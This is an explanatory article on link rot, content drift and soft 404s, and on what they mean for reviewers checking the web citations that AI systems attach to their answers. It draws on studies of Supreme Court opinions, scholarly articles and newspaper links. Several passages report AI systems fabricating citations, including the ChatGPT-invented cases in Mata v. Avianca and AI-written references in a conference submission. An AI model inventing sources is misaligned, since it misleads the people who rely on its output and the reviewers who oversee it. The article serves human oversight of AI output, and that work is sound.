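# Source decay and the checking of AI-generated citations

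## What does checking a cited source require?

AI systems that search the web usually attach links to the sentences they write, so that people can check whether the linked page supports the sentence. But web pages move, change and disappear, and a link that worked when the answer was written may no longer work when someone follows it. Computer scientists and legal scholars had measured this decay for years before AI systems began citing sources, but the amount of machine-written text that people can check only through such links is new.

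Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a manual page for developers who build on its Claude models, includes a small example. The model searches for the mathematician Claude Shannon's date of birth and writes, "Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan". It attaches a link to the Wikipedia article on Shannon, and the system stores a short quotation from the article next to the link. The quotation gives the dates of Shannon's birth and death but breaks off partway through a list of his professions and does not mention Petoskey.

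Suppose a reviewer comes to this sentence a year later. (A reviewer here is any person who checks AI output against its sources, such as a judge, an editor, an auditor or a paid rater.) The stored quotation settles the date. For the birthplace the reviewer needs the page itself, and a good deal has to go right:

1. The source existed. The AI did not make up the article or its address.
2. The address still works.
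3. The page is the version the AI read, at least in the part that matters. Wikipedia's editors may have rewritten the article many times over without touching the birthplace.
4. The passage supports the claim.
5. The reviewer looks.

The fourth condition has the longest history in research on AI citations. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined verifiability as having citations that fully support every statement, with each citation supporting the statement it is attached to. Their human raters audited four early AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and that 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Those products are long out of date, but the definition is still in use.

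Ordinary readers seldom look at cited sources. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. A reviewer with a duty to check will click far more often, but probably not on every link. A deep research agent, which searches and reads many pages in several steps before writing a long report, can cite more than a hundred links in that report. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, counted an average of 113 links per question for Google's agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

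The five conditions multiply. Write $E$ for "the source existed", $W$ for "the address works", $V$ for "the relevant part is as the AI read it", $S$ for "the passage supports the claim" and $L$ for "the reviewer looks". The chance that the reviewer follows the link and confirms the sentence is

$$P(E)\cdot P(W\mid E)\cdot P(V\mid E,W)\cdot P(S\mid E,W,V)\cdot P(L\mid E,W,V,S)$$

Each factor is the chance that one condition holds given that the earlier ones do, so the product is exact even when the conditions depend on one another.

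On the day of the answer, the reviewer's chance of confirming a sentence might be 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.75 × 0.50, or about 35%. The fourth factor is close to Liu and colleagues' figure, and the others are invented. If decay lowers the second factor to 0.80 and the third to 0.75 over three years, and the others stay the same, the chance falls to about 21%. The reviewer then confirms about 38% fewer sentences than before.

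The relative loss stays at 38% however diligent the reviewer is, but source decay causes a larger absolute loss when the reviewer opens more links. If the reviewer opens one link in ten instead of one in two, the fall is only from 7% to 4%, and nearly everything that goes unchecked does so because nobody looked.

A check that ends in a refutation is also useful, often more so than one that ends in a confirmation. It needs every condition except the fourth. With the same numbers but without that factor, the chance of reaching either verdict is 46% on the first day and 28.5% three years later.

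### Addresses, status codes and snapshots

A web address, or URL, names a computer (the server) and a page on it. When the reviewer clicks a link, the browser sends a request to that server. The server returns a three-digit HTTP status code, usually with a page. HTTP is the set of rules that browsers and servers use to communicate. Code 200 means success. Code 404 means the server found no such page, or its operator prefers not to disclose whether it exists. Code 403 means the server could read the request but will not provide the page.

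A 403 error does not necessarily mean that a link is broken. Many publishers block automated programs but not human readers, so a program that tests links may get a 403 from a page that opens normally for a reviewer. For this reason, Rao and colleagues did not count 403s as broken when they tested AI-written links in bulk. When they retried such addresses with an automated browser, 99.7% of the pages were live.

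Link rot means that a cited web address no longer leads to a working page. Content drift means that the address still works but the page has changed since someone cited it. Klein and Van de Sompel (2015), in *Reference rot in web-based scholarly communication and link decoration*, describe drift as gradual, with the page representing less and less of what the author meant to cite. They and their collaborators coined the term "reference rot" to cover both problems.

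In the formula, link rot lowers the second factor and content drift lowers the third. Drift is most harmful when the page still loads normally but no longer supports the claim, which is silent drift. If a Wikipedia editor deleted Shannon's birthplace, Petoskey, the reviewer would find an article that looked complete but didn't mention the town, and might well conclude that the AI had made up the birthplace.

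A stale link is a dead link to a page that once existed. A fabricated citation, which many papers call "hallucinated", refers to a page or work that never existed. Stale links result from ordinary decay and fabricated citations from a failure of the AI system, but a reviewer who clicks on either may get the same 404 error.

A server can return a 200 status code, which signals success, even when the requested page is missing. The error page or substitute page it sends in these cases is called a soft 404. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, tested for soft 404s by asking some 1,500 websites for pages that could not exist, at addresses made of 16 random characters. Of the sites that answered, 13.1% returned a 200, often with the home page or a list of products. A link checker that relies on status codes would count all of those addresses as working.

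Other 200 responses contain a bot test, or an empty page that fills in only when a browser runs its scripts. Zhang's automatic labeling classified about a fifth of the pages that a simple program received with a 200 as missing their main content. A person using a browser would have seen many of these pages properly, so the figure is more relevant to automated checking than to a reviewer checking by hand.

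A snapshot is a dated copy of a web page that an archive keeps (the technical literature calls it a "memento"). The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine is the best-known collection. If a snapshot exists from close to the day the AI read the page, the reviewer can use it in place of the live page, which satisfies both the second and third conditions.

### Where an AI's citations come from

How much a reviewer has to go on, apart from the link, depends on how the AI came by the citation.

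A language model can write a web address from patterns it learned in training, as it does other text. According to Anthropic, Claude answers without searching when a question rests on established facts. Any link in such an answer comes from the model's memory, unless the user supplied it. Rao and colleagues suspect that products with web search sometimes write addresses from memory too. This kind of citation gives the reviewer only an address. Because the model read nothing at that address, there is no passage on file or time of reading, and "the version the AI read" has no clear meaning. The first condition is also at its weakest here, since nothing tied the address to a real page when the model wrote it.

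A model with a search tool receives a list of results from a search service and can cite one without opening the page, as with Shannon's birthplace. In Anthropic's system, the citation contains the address, the title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. The search result adds the date the site last changed, which may not be close to the date the AI read it. The rest of what the model received reaches the developer encrypted, so a reviewer cannot read it.

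Google's documentation for its Gemini models describes a differently structured record. The record lists the search queries and connects a link, title and domain to a specific passage of the answer. The sample response includes no page text or retrieval time. In it, Gemini gives a weekend temperature forecast for Chicago and links to a Google results page for Chicago weather. A week later, that link will show a different forecast, and nothing in the record indicates what the page said originally.

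An agent that opens pages can leave the most evidence for a reviewer. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the manual page for the function that loads a page in full, describes a response that contains the page's full text and the time of retrieval. If the developer has switched citations on, the response also includes the cited passage and its position in the text. The tool opens only addresses that came from the user or from earlier results, never one the model composed, which removes one route to a fabricated citation. A provenance record is stored evidence of what an AI system retrieved, when it retrieved it, and which passage it relied on. A reviewer who has one can check the AI's sentence against the text it worked from, even after the live page has gone.

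OpenAI's system logs searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions, so a reviewer with access to the log can tell whether the model opened a source or the source only appeared in the search results. Developers can also request a list of every URL the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations in the answer.

All of this goes to the developer who calls the model through a programming interface, and it helps a later reviewer only if the developer keeps it. A person reading an answer in a chat window gets less information. Among the services Chen and colleagues tested, only Anthropic's programming interface provided the time it retrieved a page, and no service showed that time to the end user.

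### Two delays

Checking a cited source involves two delays. The first is between when a crawler or fetching program copies a page and when the AI answers from the copy. The second is between the answer and the review.

Chen and colleagues measured the first delay in the autumn of 2026. They put pages with unguessable codes on their own servers, asked AI services about them, changed the pages and asked again. OpenAI's service began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, but about 60% of its follow-up answers still reflected the old page even after it had fetched the new one. Anthropic's and xAI's services gave outdated answers for a day or more. The researchers also asked about some 90 public home pages that change often, and 65% of Anthropic's answers came from a copy more than an hour old and 7% from a copy more than a week old. Google's service, which they tested on public data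 feeds, was almost always current. When a model cites a source from memory, the first delay extends back to when its training data was collected.

Pages do change on this scale. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes a test that repeatedly fetched the pages behind a large set of search queries. In that test, 477 pages had changed after an hour, 699 after a day and 1,195 after a week. Even for questions with timeless answers, the estimated half-life of a page was 22 days. The test counted any change to a page's main text, including many that would not affect a given claim. Still, a reviewer who clicks within a minute of the answer may see a different text from the one the AI used, so the third factor in the numerical example began at 0.98 rather than 1.

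The second delay is usually far longer, because most human oversight happens well after the AI answers. For citations, oversight means that a person with the standing to accept, correct or reject an AI's output has enough evidence to judge it. The other side in a lawsuit reads a brief after it is filed, and an appeal court may read it years later. Auditors sample last year's decisions. An investigation starts after something has gone wrong, and by then several people may have passed the AI's report along.

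Rao and colleagues describe two cases in which AI-generated citations were discovered only after the document had been submitted. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court sanctioned a lawyer who had submitted a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented. In the other case, reviewers spotted AI-generated references in a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and its authors withdrew it.

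In October 2026, Zhang revisited nearly 4,800 web addresses that AI systems had cited in 2023 when answering questions written by experts. Anyone auditing those answers three years later would find that 11% of the pairs of claim and source lead to a dead address.

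## How many web sources cited in court opinions are lost?

Federal appeals judges in the United States have cited web pages since 1996, long enough for researchers to check what happened to those pages. Citations in court opinions need to last because courts follow earlier decisions, a doctrine called stare decisis. A judge in 2040 may need to know exactly what a judge in 2010 relied on and how much weight it deserved. This is fairly easy with printed sources, because once a case appears in a bound volume, every later reader finds the same words on the same page.

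Some judges were wary of the web early on. In *Fenner v. Suthers* (2002), prison officials wanted a federal court in Colorado to take judicial notice of several medical websites, which means accepting their contents as settled fact. The judge refused, partly because a website's owner can change it at will, so the officials, the judge and any appeal court might not be "literally on the same page" if they visited on different dates.

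Other courts did use web sources. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're a Judge* (Barger, 2002) describes a case that depended on a securities industry arbitration code. Neither side had put the relevant sections in the record, so the appeals court took the text from a website. By 2002 the web address no longer worked.

Most web citations matter less than that one. They tend to appear in footnotes, concurrences or dissents, and in Texas they made up less than 2% of the courts' citations on average, according to the ABA Journal's *'Link rot' is degrading legal research and case cites* (2013). But judges also use the web to find facts that neither party presented. The legal scholar Allison Orr Larsen examined more than a hundred of the Supreme Court's most important cases from 2000 to 2010 and found such facts in 56% of them. Neither side had a chance to dispute those facts in court, so a reader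 who doubts one has little besides the citation to check it with.

### What the Harvard researchers counted

The best-known figures come from Jonathan Zittrain, Kendra Albert and Lawrence Lessig, who published them in 2014. In June 2013 they searched a database of every Supreme Court opinion for web addresses and found 555 after removing duplicates. A program then requested each address, and 353 returned status code 200, which means the request succeeded. The other 202, or 36%, returned a different code or did not respond.

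Over the next two days, research assistants opened all 353 apparently working links. For each one, they read the footnote to learn what the Justice had meant to cite, then looked for it on the page. They found the cited material for 277 links. About half of the 555 links had therefore failed, and a program that checked only status codes would have missed more than a quarter of the failures.

The assistants could catch these cases because they knew from the footnote what the link should lead to. After one overhaul of the White House website, for example, every link to a press release from the early 2000s led to the press office's home page. Anyone looking for a particular press release would see at once that it was missing.

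Most of the 76 hidden failures were what a reader would call dead links, though, rather than content drift. Thirty-two links redirected to another page, 29 led to an error page and three led to a blank page, all of which are soft 404s or close to it. The assistants marked only five pages as updated and put the remaining seven under "other". In terms of the five conditions for checking a source, the address worked for about 52% of the links, and about 96% of those pages still had the cited material.

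The 96% is probably too high. Without saved copies of the original pages, the assistants could tell when a page no longer covered its original subject, but they would seldom notice a changed figure or a missing sentence. They did find one changed figure, the number of stations on the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's website, which no longer matched the number in a 2009 Supreme Court dissent. The Corporation updates that number without dating the change.

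The same researchers reported a higher loss for law journals, concluding that more than 70% of the links had failed, but that figure needs correcting. In September 2012 they collected nearly 13,700 links from the footnotes of the *Harvard Law Review*, the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology* and the *Harvard Human Rights Journal*, going back to the late 1990s. Between 60% and 67% of the links in each journal returned status code 200. There were too many links to open by hand, so the researchers drew a random sample within each status code, and an assistant compared each sampled page with its footnote. Depending on the journal, only 27% to 34% of the sampled links still led to the cited material.

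But their sample contained too many broken links. For the *Human Rights Journal*, it included about a third of the links that had returned a 404 but only about a fifth of those that had returned a 200. Links that returned a 200 made up at least 60% of every journal's total, and roughly two-thirds of those sampled still led to the right material. Weighting each group by its real size puts the loss between 55% and 62%. That is more than half, but lower than the 70% figure that the North Carolina Bar Association (2025) was still repeating to lawyers in March 2025. The Supreme Court figure is not affected, because the assistants opened every link that returned a 200.

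### Lower and higher counts

In *Something Rotten in the State of Legal Citation*, Liebler and Liebert (2013), two law librarians in Chicago, had reported a lower figure for the same court. They searched the Lexis database for web citations in Supreme Court opinions up to the term that ended in 2010. They found 430 links in 144 cases, and 29% of the links were invalid. They also recorded who wrote each opinion, what type of file each link led to and whether the site belonged to a government.

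The gap exists mainly because Liebler and Liebert counted only link rot. They counted a link as failed if it led to an error page and as valid if the page loaded, even if the cited material was gone. The Harvard researchers also tested their links somewhat later and covered two more terms of the Court. Their status check allows a rough estimate of how much each difference mattered. Using status codes alone, they would have reported a loss of 36%, seven points above Liebler and Liebert's figure. Reading the pages added another 14 points, so about two-thirds of the gap seems to come from having people read them.

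Barger's study is older than either. She searched Westlaw for every opinion of the Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts through 2001 that contained "http". She then pasted each address into a browser exactly as the opinion gave it, once in the spring of 2002 and again in late summer. Of 361 citations, 165 (46%) were unavailable. Writers often cite the study for its figure of 84.6%, which covers only opinions from 1997, where 11 of 13 web citations had failed by 2002. Of the 176 citations in opinions from 2001, 34% had failed.

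Her definition of failure was also the broadest of the three, covering pages that had changed, moved, vanished or begun to require a password, as well as addresses mistyped in the opinion. Frank Wagner, who prepared the Supreme Court's opinions for publication, told Barger that several pages on the Georgia parole board's site had disappeared before he could check them against an opinion. He persuaded the site's administrator to restore them temporarily, and they came down again after the opinion was published.

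Studies differ on whether older links fail more often. In Barger's data, the share of links lost falls with each later year, from 85% for 1997 to 34% for 2001. Liebler and Liebert found no clear relationship between a link's age and its condition, and no difference between government sites and others.

The Chesapeake Project, run by a group of law libraries, archives legal and policy documents that exist only online. It provides better evidence on age because its librarians rechecked the same 579 addresses each year. Liebler and Liebert report that 8% were dead in 2008, 14% in 2009, 28% in 2010, 30% in 2011 and 38% in 2012. Links in that collection clearly failed with age, though at an uneven pace. A single check of the Supreme Court's links could easily miss such a trend, because the early years contributed few links, 2008 alone contributed more than 90, and one redesign of a popular site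 can break a batch of recent links at once.

### Two lost citations

Justice Samuel Alito cited a website by its domain name in a footnote to his separate opinion in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California law restricting the sale of violent video games to minors. The site later disappeared, and a stranger bought the domain and posted a message for anyone who followed the citation. According to Time, the message began, "Aren't you glad you didn't cite to this Web page?" The stranger then pointed out that Justice Alito had, and that anyone could have bought the domain to comment on how short-lived online information is.

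A program that checks only whether a page loads could count this link as working. A person would notice that the original page was gone, but only because the new owner was open about it. Someone with other motives could have put up a page that seemed to support or contradict Alito's footnote, and readers would have had no easy way to know that the site had changed hands. The Columbia Journalism Review lists the malicious takeover of valuable links among the harms of broken links.

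In *Scott v. Harris*, a driver named Harris fled from the police, and an officer named Scott ended the chase by ramming his car. The crash left Harris quadriplegic, and he sued for excessive force, according to Justia's summary (2007). When a court decides such a suit without a trial, it normally has to view the facts in the light most favorable to the party opposing that decision, here Harris. But a camera in a police car had filmed the chase, and the Supreme Court ruled for Scott. Wasserman (2008) points out in *Video Evidence and Summary Judgment* that the Court relied almost entirely on the film and disregarded testimony that contradicted it.

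Justice John Paul Stevens had watched the same film and thought it ambiguous enough that a jury should decide. The majority replied by posting the video on the Court's website, giving the address in a footnote and saying that it was happy to let the tape "speak for itself". Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that the footage had affected his view. SCOTUSblog, which covers the Court, quoted his advice that interested readers should watch it through the link.

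By 2013 the link to the chase video was dead because the Court had moved the video to a new address on its website without redirecting the old one. Liebler and Liebert found the same problem in a 2008 case about a video that prosecutors had shown a jury to convey the loss of a murder victim. Anyone who searched the Court's site could find both videos, but a reader who stopped at the error page had only the Justices' conflicting descriptions of the chase. Wasserman criticizes the ruling on the grounds that no video speaks for itself, so the majority's account cannot replace the footage.

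Both videos were on the Court's own server, where nobody had a reason to hide them. Links to other courts' websites have broken too. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2010), the Justices blocked a plan to show a trial by live video in other courthouses. They cited a federal appeals court's online announcement of the locations, and that link stopped working within about three years.

### Since 2014

Nobody seems to have repeated these counts for court opinions. The Columbia Journalism Review and the North Carolina Bar Association used the 2014 figure for the Supreme Court when they wrote about link rot. The share of court citations that fail today is therefore unknown, and it may differ for recent opinions because the Court now tries to save a PDF of the web material it cites.

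The government pages that courts often cite have become less stable. According to the Wikipedia article *2025 United States government online resource removals*, federal agencies have removed or altered more than 8,000 web pages and about 3,000 datasets since January 2025, following executive orders by President Donald Trump. Over 3,000 of the pages belonged to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Much of the material concerned public health, environmental policy, gender identity and diversity programs.

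Courts are probably more exposed to source decay than most other writers. Government sites accounted for about 42% of the web citations in Barger's study, and the Census Bureau's site was cited most often among them. Judges also take judicial notice of facts from government websites. In *Trump Admin's Agency Records Purge Tests Judicial Notice*, Gryskiewicz (2026) asks what happens to that practice when the government alters its own pages. An altered page is harder for a later reader to detect than a missing one, because it still loads and carries an agency's name.

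Nobody seems to have worked out how many of the 8,000 pages appear in court opinions, either. Government pages also disappeared before 2025. Each new administration replaces the entire White House website on inauguration day, and in 2013 the Chesapeake Project libraries reported that more than half of the .gov links in their original collection no longer worked.

### From judges' links to AI links

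The court studies measure almost only decay. A judge or clerk had normally seen the page before citing it, so apart from typing errors, nearly every source had existed. We can't safely assume this about links written by an AI, or about recent court filings, some of which cite cases that an AI invented. A count of dead links in AI answers may therefore include links to pages that never existed.

The Supreme Court's 50% also doesn't indicate how fast an AI's links will fail. It combines links ranging from about one to 17 years old, and it describes the web as it was in 2013. Rates from that period may not hold for a different set of pages. After about three years, the Chesapeake collection had lost 28% of its links, while Zhang found dead addresses behind only 11% of the claim-source pairs from 2023 AI answers. The two collections differ in subject, decade and who picked the pages, and any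 of these could account for the gap.

The Harvard assistants also had an easier task than many reviewers of AI output. They checked whether the cited material was still on the page, while a reviewer often has to confirm a single date or percentage. The small amount of drift in the Supreme Court data therefore doesn't show that such details rarely change.

The finding about status codes applies more directly to AI citations, because a server responds the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the link. Of the Supreme Court links that returned a 200 (success) code, 22% no longer led to the cited material. That share will vary between sets of links, and estimating it requires opening a sample of the pages.

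## How fast do the web sources of scholarly articles vanish or change?

The Harvard researchers had no saved copies of the pages that the Supreme Court cited, but two studies of scholarly articles searched web archives for snapshots from around the time an author cited a page. Both studies came from Hiberlink, a joint project of Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Edinburgh.

The earlier study, *Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2014), started from 3.5 million articles that appeared between 1997 and 2012. They came from arXiv (a preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science), the publisher Elsevier, and PubMed Central (an archive of biomedical papers). About 1.84 million were full-length articles in science, technology or medicine. Of those, about 393,000 cited the "web at large", meaning project sites, blogs, software pages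 and anything else online that is not a journal article, and they contained 1,059,742 such references.

*The Trouble With Reference Rot* (infoDOCKET, 2015) reports that 13% of the links in arXiv articles from 2012 were dead, as were 22% of those in Elsevier articles from the same year. A program had requested every link and retried the failures two weeks later. Older articles had lost a larger share of their links, but the 2012 articles were less than two years old when tested, as Klein and Van de Sompel later pointed out.

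In the study's best-known finding, Klein and colleagues concluded that one article in five suffers from reference rot, or seven in ten among articles that cite the web. They got the one-in-five figure by extrapolating from one of their three collections to the scientific literature as a whole. They tested whether a reader could get back to what the author had seen, which requires a snapshot from close to the publication date. About 75% of the links had no snapshot within two weeks of publication, so missing snapshots probably account for much of the seven-in-ten figure. Some of the pages without snapshots may have been online and unchanged.

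### Finding out what a page used to say

Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016), in *Scholarly Context Adrift*, took the same million references and measured how much the text of the cited pages had changed. Nobody had recorded the day on which each author read each page, so they used the article's publication date instead. Their method had three steps:

1. Search 19 web archives for the last snapshot before publication and the first one after it.
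2. Compare the two. If the text is identical, assume that the page did not change in between and that either snapshot shows what the author cited.
3. Fetch the live page (they did this in August 2015) and compare it with the snapshot closer to publication.

Most references dropped out along the way.

| Stage | References left |
|---|---|
| All references to the web at large | 1,059,742 |
| Archives supplied a snapshot from before and one from after publication | 680,136 |
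| Both snapshots contained text that a program could compare | 648,253 |
| The two snapshots were identical | 313,591 |
| The live page still loaded and had readable text | 241,091 |
| The live text was identical to the snapshot | 57,026 |

The archives had no snapshot for about 152,000 references, and for another 162,000 they had snapshots from only one side of the publication date. For the rest, the researchers compared a snapshot from before publication with one from after. This step excluded the most references, nearly 335,000, because the two snapshots differed and the researchers could not tell which version the author had read. Of the 313,591 references whose snapshots matched, 21% were dead on the live web.

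To compare texts, the researchers used four standard measures and scaled each to run from 0 to 100. Simhash reduces a text to a 64-bit fingerprint and counts how many bits differ, which makes it sensitive to word order and small edits. Cosine similarity compares how often each word occurs and gives more weight to distinctive words. The other two, Jaccard and Sørensen–Dice, compare the sets of characters in the two texts, $A$ and $B$:

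$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}\qquad D=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

The researchers use "birds eat cats" and "birds eat cake" to show how the four measures differ. The first phrase has ten distinct characters, counting the space, and the second has the same ten plus a "k". Jaccard is therefore 10/11, or 90.9 out of 100, and Sørensen–Dice is 20/21, or 95.2. Cosine falls to 50.3 because one of the three words is different, and Simhash is 73.4. If the second phrase is "cats eat birds" instead, Simhash is 67.2 and the other three are 100.

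Two texts counted as identical only if they scored 100 on all four measures. The researchers tested this rule on about 121,000 pairs of snapshots that the original web servers had labeled as the same version, and 98.9% of the pairs passed.

By this standard, 184,065 of the 241,091 live pages, or 76%, had changed since publication.

### What "changed" means

"Changed" here means any difference in the text that the measures detected, so a revised copyright year counts the same as a retracted finding. Nobody compared the pages with the articles to see whether they still supported the articles' claims, so the 76% does not measure how often sources silently stopped supporting the claims that cite them.

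For many references, the change would hardly matter. Nearly a third of the million references led to a website's front page. The most common, with 6,697 citations, was the home page of R, a programming language for statistics. If an author cites that page to credit the software, the announcement of a new release there hardly affects the citation. Jones and colleagues raise this point and say that settling it would require a survey of authors and readers.

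They also report a looser standard, which counts a page as stable if its four scores average more than 80. For articles from 2012, about 25% of the cited pages were unchanged three years later, but 60% to 70% met the looser standard. That standard is probably too loose, though. Any two long English pages use nearly the same set of characters, so Jaccard and Sørensen–Dice will be close to 100 regardless of content. A page could then pass with scores in the low 60s on the other two measures.

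The selection of references biases the result in the other direction, because the final comparison excluded any page that changed between its two snapshots, and so tended to lose the most changeable pages. The blog post *Reference Rot Is Worse Than You Think* (2016) argues that those pages were probably unstable even as authors were citing them. The home page of the IceCube Neutrino Observatory, for example, changed completely between May and August 2009, while a paper citing it was on its way to publication. By contrast, a table on a University of Hawaii astronomy page was still identical 19 years after a 1997 paper cited it.

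A study of newspaper links comes closer to measuring the changes that matter to a reader. John Bowers, Clare Stanton and Jonathan Zittrain described it in the Columbia Journalism Review. Reviewers opened 4,500 working links from New York Times articles and judged whether each page still had the information the article referred to. Only 13% had drifted by that standard, from 4% of links in 2019 articles to 25% of links in 2009 articles. The true share may be higher, because a person looking at a live page can miss an altered number. But most of the gap between 13% and 76% probably exists because the studies measured different things.

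### The half-life of a link

Researchers often express link rot as a half-life, the time it takes for half of a set of links to die. If $S(t)$ is the share of links that still work after $t$ years and $h$ is the half-life, then

$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

D-Lib Magazine, an online journal about digital libraries, provides a good worked case. McCown, Chan and colleagues, in *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine*, collected 4,387 addresses from articles that appeared between 1995 and 2004. They requested each one three times a week for 25 weeks. At the start 27.8% failed, and at the end 29.5% did. (On one day in October 2004 the failures jumped by 3.4% because the National Science Foundation's websites were having trouble, then fell back. A single check will always catch a few temporary outages like this.)

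At the last check, 6% of the links from 2004 were dead, compared with 52% of those from 1995. The share of dead links rose by about five percentage points for each year of age and reached half at about ten years. With a half-life of $h=10$ years, the formula gives 81% of links working after three years, 71% after five and 25% after twenty. This means 6.7% of the surviving links die each year. The chance of a working address in the numerical example at the start fell at almost exactly this rate, from 0.99 to 0.80 over three years.

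McCown and colleagues fitted a straight line to their data, not this curve. The two are close over the nine years they covered, but after about 19 years the line reaches zero, while the curve still has 27% of the links working. We can't tell from their data which is right.

McCown and colleagues list shorter half-lives for other collections: about two years for a random set of 361 pages that Koehler followed from 1996, and about four years for links in two computing journals. From a larger set of computer science papers, they calculated a half-life of about six years, or 17 if they included the links from 1993. They suggest that D-Lib's authors chose more durable pages because many of them worked on digital preservation.

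More recently, *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) estimated that addresses on German university websites turn over at a rate of 27% a year, a half-life of 2.2 years. The estimate comes from comparing crawls, so it covers all the addresses a crawler finds, most of which are pages no author ever cited.

### Why a constant rate misleads

Losses tend to come early, whereas the formula treats a ten-year-old page as no safer than a new one. The clearest evidence comes from social media, where researchers can follow a post from the moment it appears. Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) tracked nearly five million tweets from the spring of 2023 for a Pew Research Center report, *When Online Content Disappears*. Within a week, 10% of the tweets had disappeared, but only another 5% disappeared over the rest of the first month.

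The same report also covers ordinary web pages. The Pew researchers drew about 91,000 pages from each year's crawl by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies large parts of the web, and requested them all in the autumn of 2023. By then, 38% of the pages from 2013 were gone, as were 31% of those from 2018, 22% from 2021 and 8% from 2023. The 2023 pages had been in the collection for only about half a year.

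Solving the formula for $h$ gives the half-life that each of these figures implies:

$$h=\frac{t}{\log_2(1/S)}$$

The implied half-life is about 4.5 years for pages from 2023, 7 for 2021, 10 for 2018 and 15 for 2013. If pages disappeared at a constant rate, these numbers would be roughly equal. The yearly batches also differ in makeup, since a smaller share of pages was gone from 2017 (26%) than from 2019 (32%), but overall the half-life is clearly longer for older batches.

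This can happen even if no page becomes more durable with age, because the short-lived pages disappear first and long-lived ones make up a growing share of the rest. Suppose half of a set of links have a half-life of one year, because they lead to event listings and job advertisements, and the other half have a half-life of 20 years. After one year 73% of the links still work, and after ten years 35% do. A researcher who checked only once, after one year, would calculate a half-life of 2.2 years and expect fewer than 5% to last ten years.

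Real collections behave similarly. Koehler's random pages had a half-life of about two years, but *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009) reports that the losses leveled off once about two-thirds had gone. Andy Jackson studied pages in the UK Web Archive and found that half had died or changed beyond recognition after one year and 60% after two, so only a fifth of the pages that survived the first year were lost in the second. Jackson warned that any average lifetime for web pages is likely to mislead.

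The largest study of page lifetimes, *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024), sampled 27.3 million addresses that the Wayback Machine had first archived between 1996 and 2021. In 2023, 64.7% of them were dead. Among the 7.4 million dead pages with archive records good enough to estimate a lifespan, half had died within 2.3 years of their first snapshot and more than 60% within five years. Front pages of websites had a median lifespan of 8.8 years, compared with 1.3 years for deep links, which lead to a particular page within a site.

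That 2.3 years can't be compared with D-Lib's ten, because McCown and colleagues counted all the links, including those that still worked, while Garg and colleagues calculated lifespans only for pages that had already died. This is like estimating the life expectancy of people born in 2000 from only those who have died so far. The difference is large even in Garg and colleagues' own data. They also report a half-life of one year for deep links. If that applied to all deep links, fewer than one in ten of those first archived between 2012 and 2021 would have survived to 2023, but about 40% did.

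The poster version of *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* gives half-lives of 15 to 20 years for addresses from the 1990s but only six months to three years for those from 2003 to 2021. If these figures also leave out pages that were still live, that omission explains much of the decline, because a page that first appeared in 2021 and was dead by 2023 can't have lived much longer than two years.

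### Why the studies disagree

The headline figures range from 13% to 65%.

| Study | Sample | What counted as dead | Share dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCown and colleagues | Links in D-Lib articles from 1995–2004, at the last check in 2005 | An error code or an empty page | 30% |
| Klein and colleagues | Links in arXiv and Elsevier articles from 2012, less than two years later | No success code on either of two tries | 13% and 22% |
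| Columbia Journalism Review | Deep links in New York Times articles from 1996–2019 | A page that was gone or unreachable | 25% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Random pages from crawls in 2013–2023, checked in 2023 | One of nine error codes, or a domain that no longer existed | 25% |
| Garg and colleagues | Archived pages from 1996–2021, checked in 2023 | Anything except a success code after redirects | 65% |

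Older links are much more likely to be dead. In the New York Times study, 6% of the deep links from 2018 were dead, compared with 43% of those from 2008 and 72% of those from 1998. The study's overall figure of 25% therefore depends on how many links the newspaper published in each year. The Old Dominion researchers aimed for equal numbers of addresses from each year back to the 1990s, while Pew's sample had nothing from before 2013.

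But age can't be the whole explanation. About 60% of the Old Dominion addresses from 2012 to 2021 were dead in 2023, while the figures for Pew's pages from 2013 to 2021 ranged from 22% to 38%.

The studies also define a dead page differently. Pew's researchers counted a page as gone only when the response left little doubt, so they treated soft 404s, 403 errors and most timeouts as working pages. The Old Dominion researchers counted every 403 and every timeout as dead, which probably includes some working pages. But they accepted any redirect that ended at a working page, including nearly 500 addresses, from 82 domains, that led to the Rick Astley music video used in the "Rickrolling" prank.

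Under both definitions, an address is dead if its domain name no longer exists. This was true of 22% of the Old Dominion addresses, while Pew found 9% of its pages on sites that no longer functioned at all. So a good part of the gap must come from which pages each team sampled.

Pew chose pages that Common Crawl had successfully copied. The Old Dominion team chose addresses from the Wayback Machine's index, and for 11% of them the archive had never recorded a normal success code. *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2025) explains that a small number of popular sites made up nearly half of the index, so the team sharply reduced those sites' share of the sample. If popular sites keep their pages online longer, this reduction would have raised the share of dead pages. The researchers do not claim that their sample represents the web and doubt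 that any sample could.

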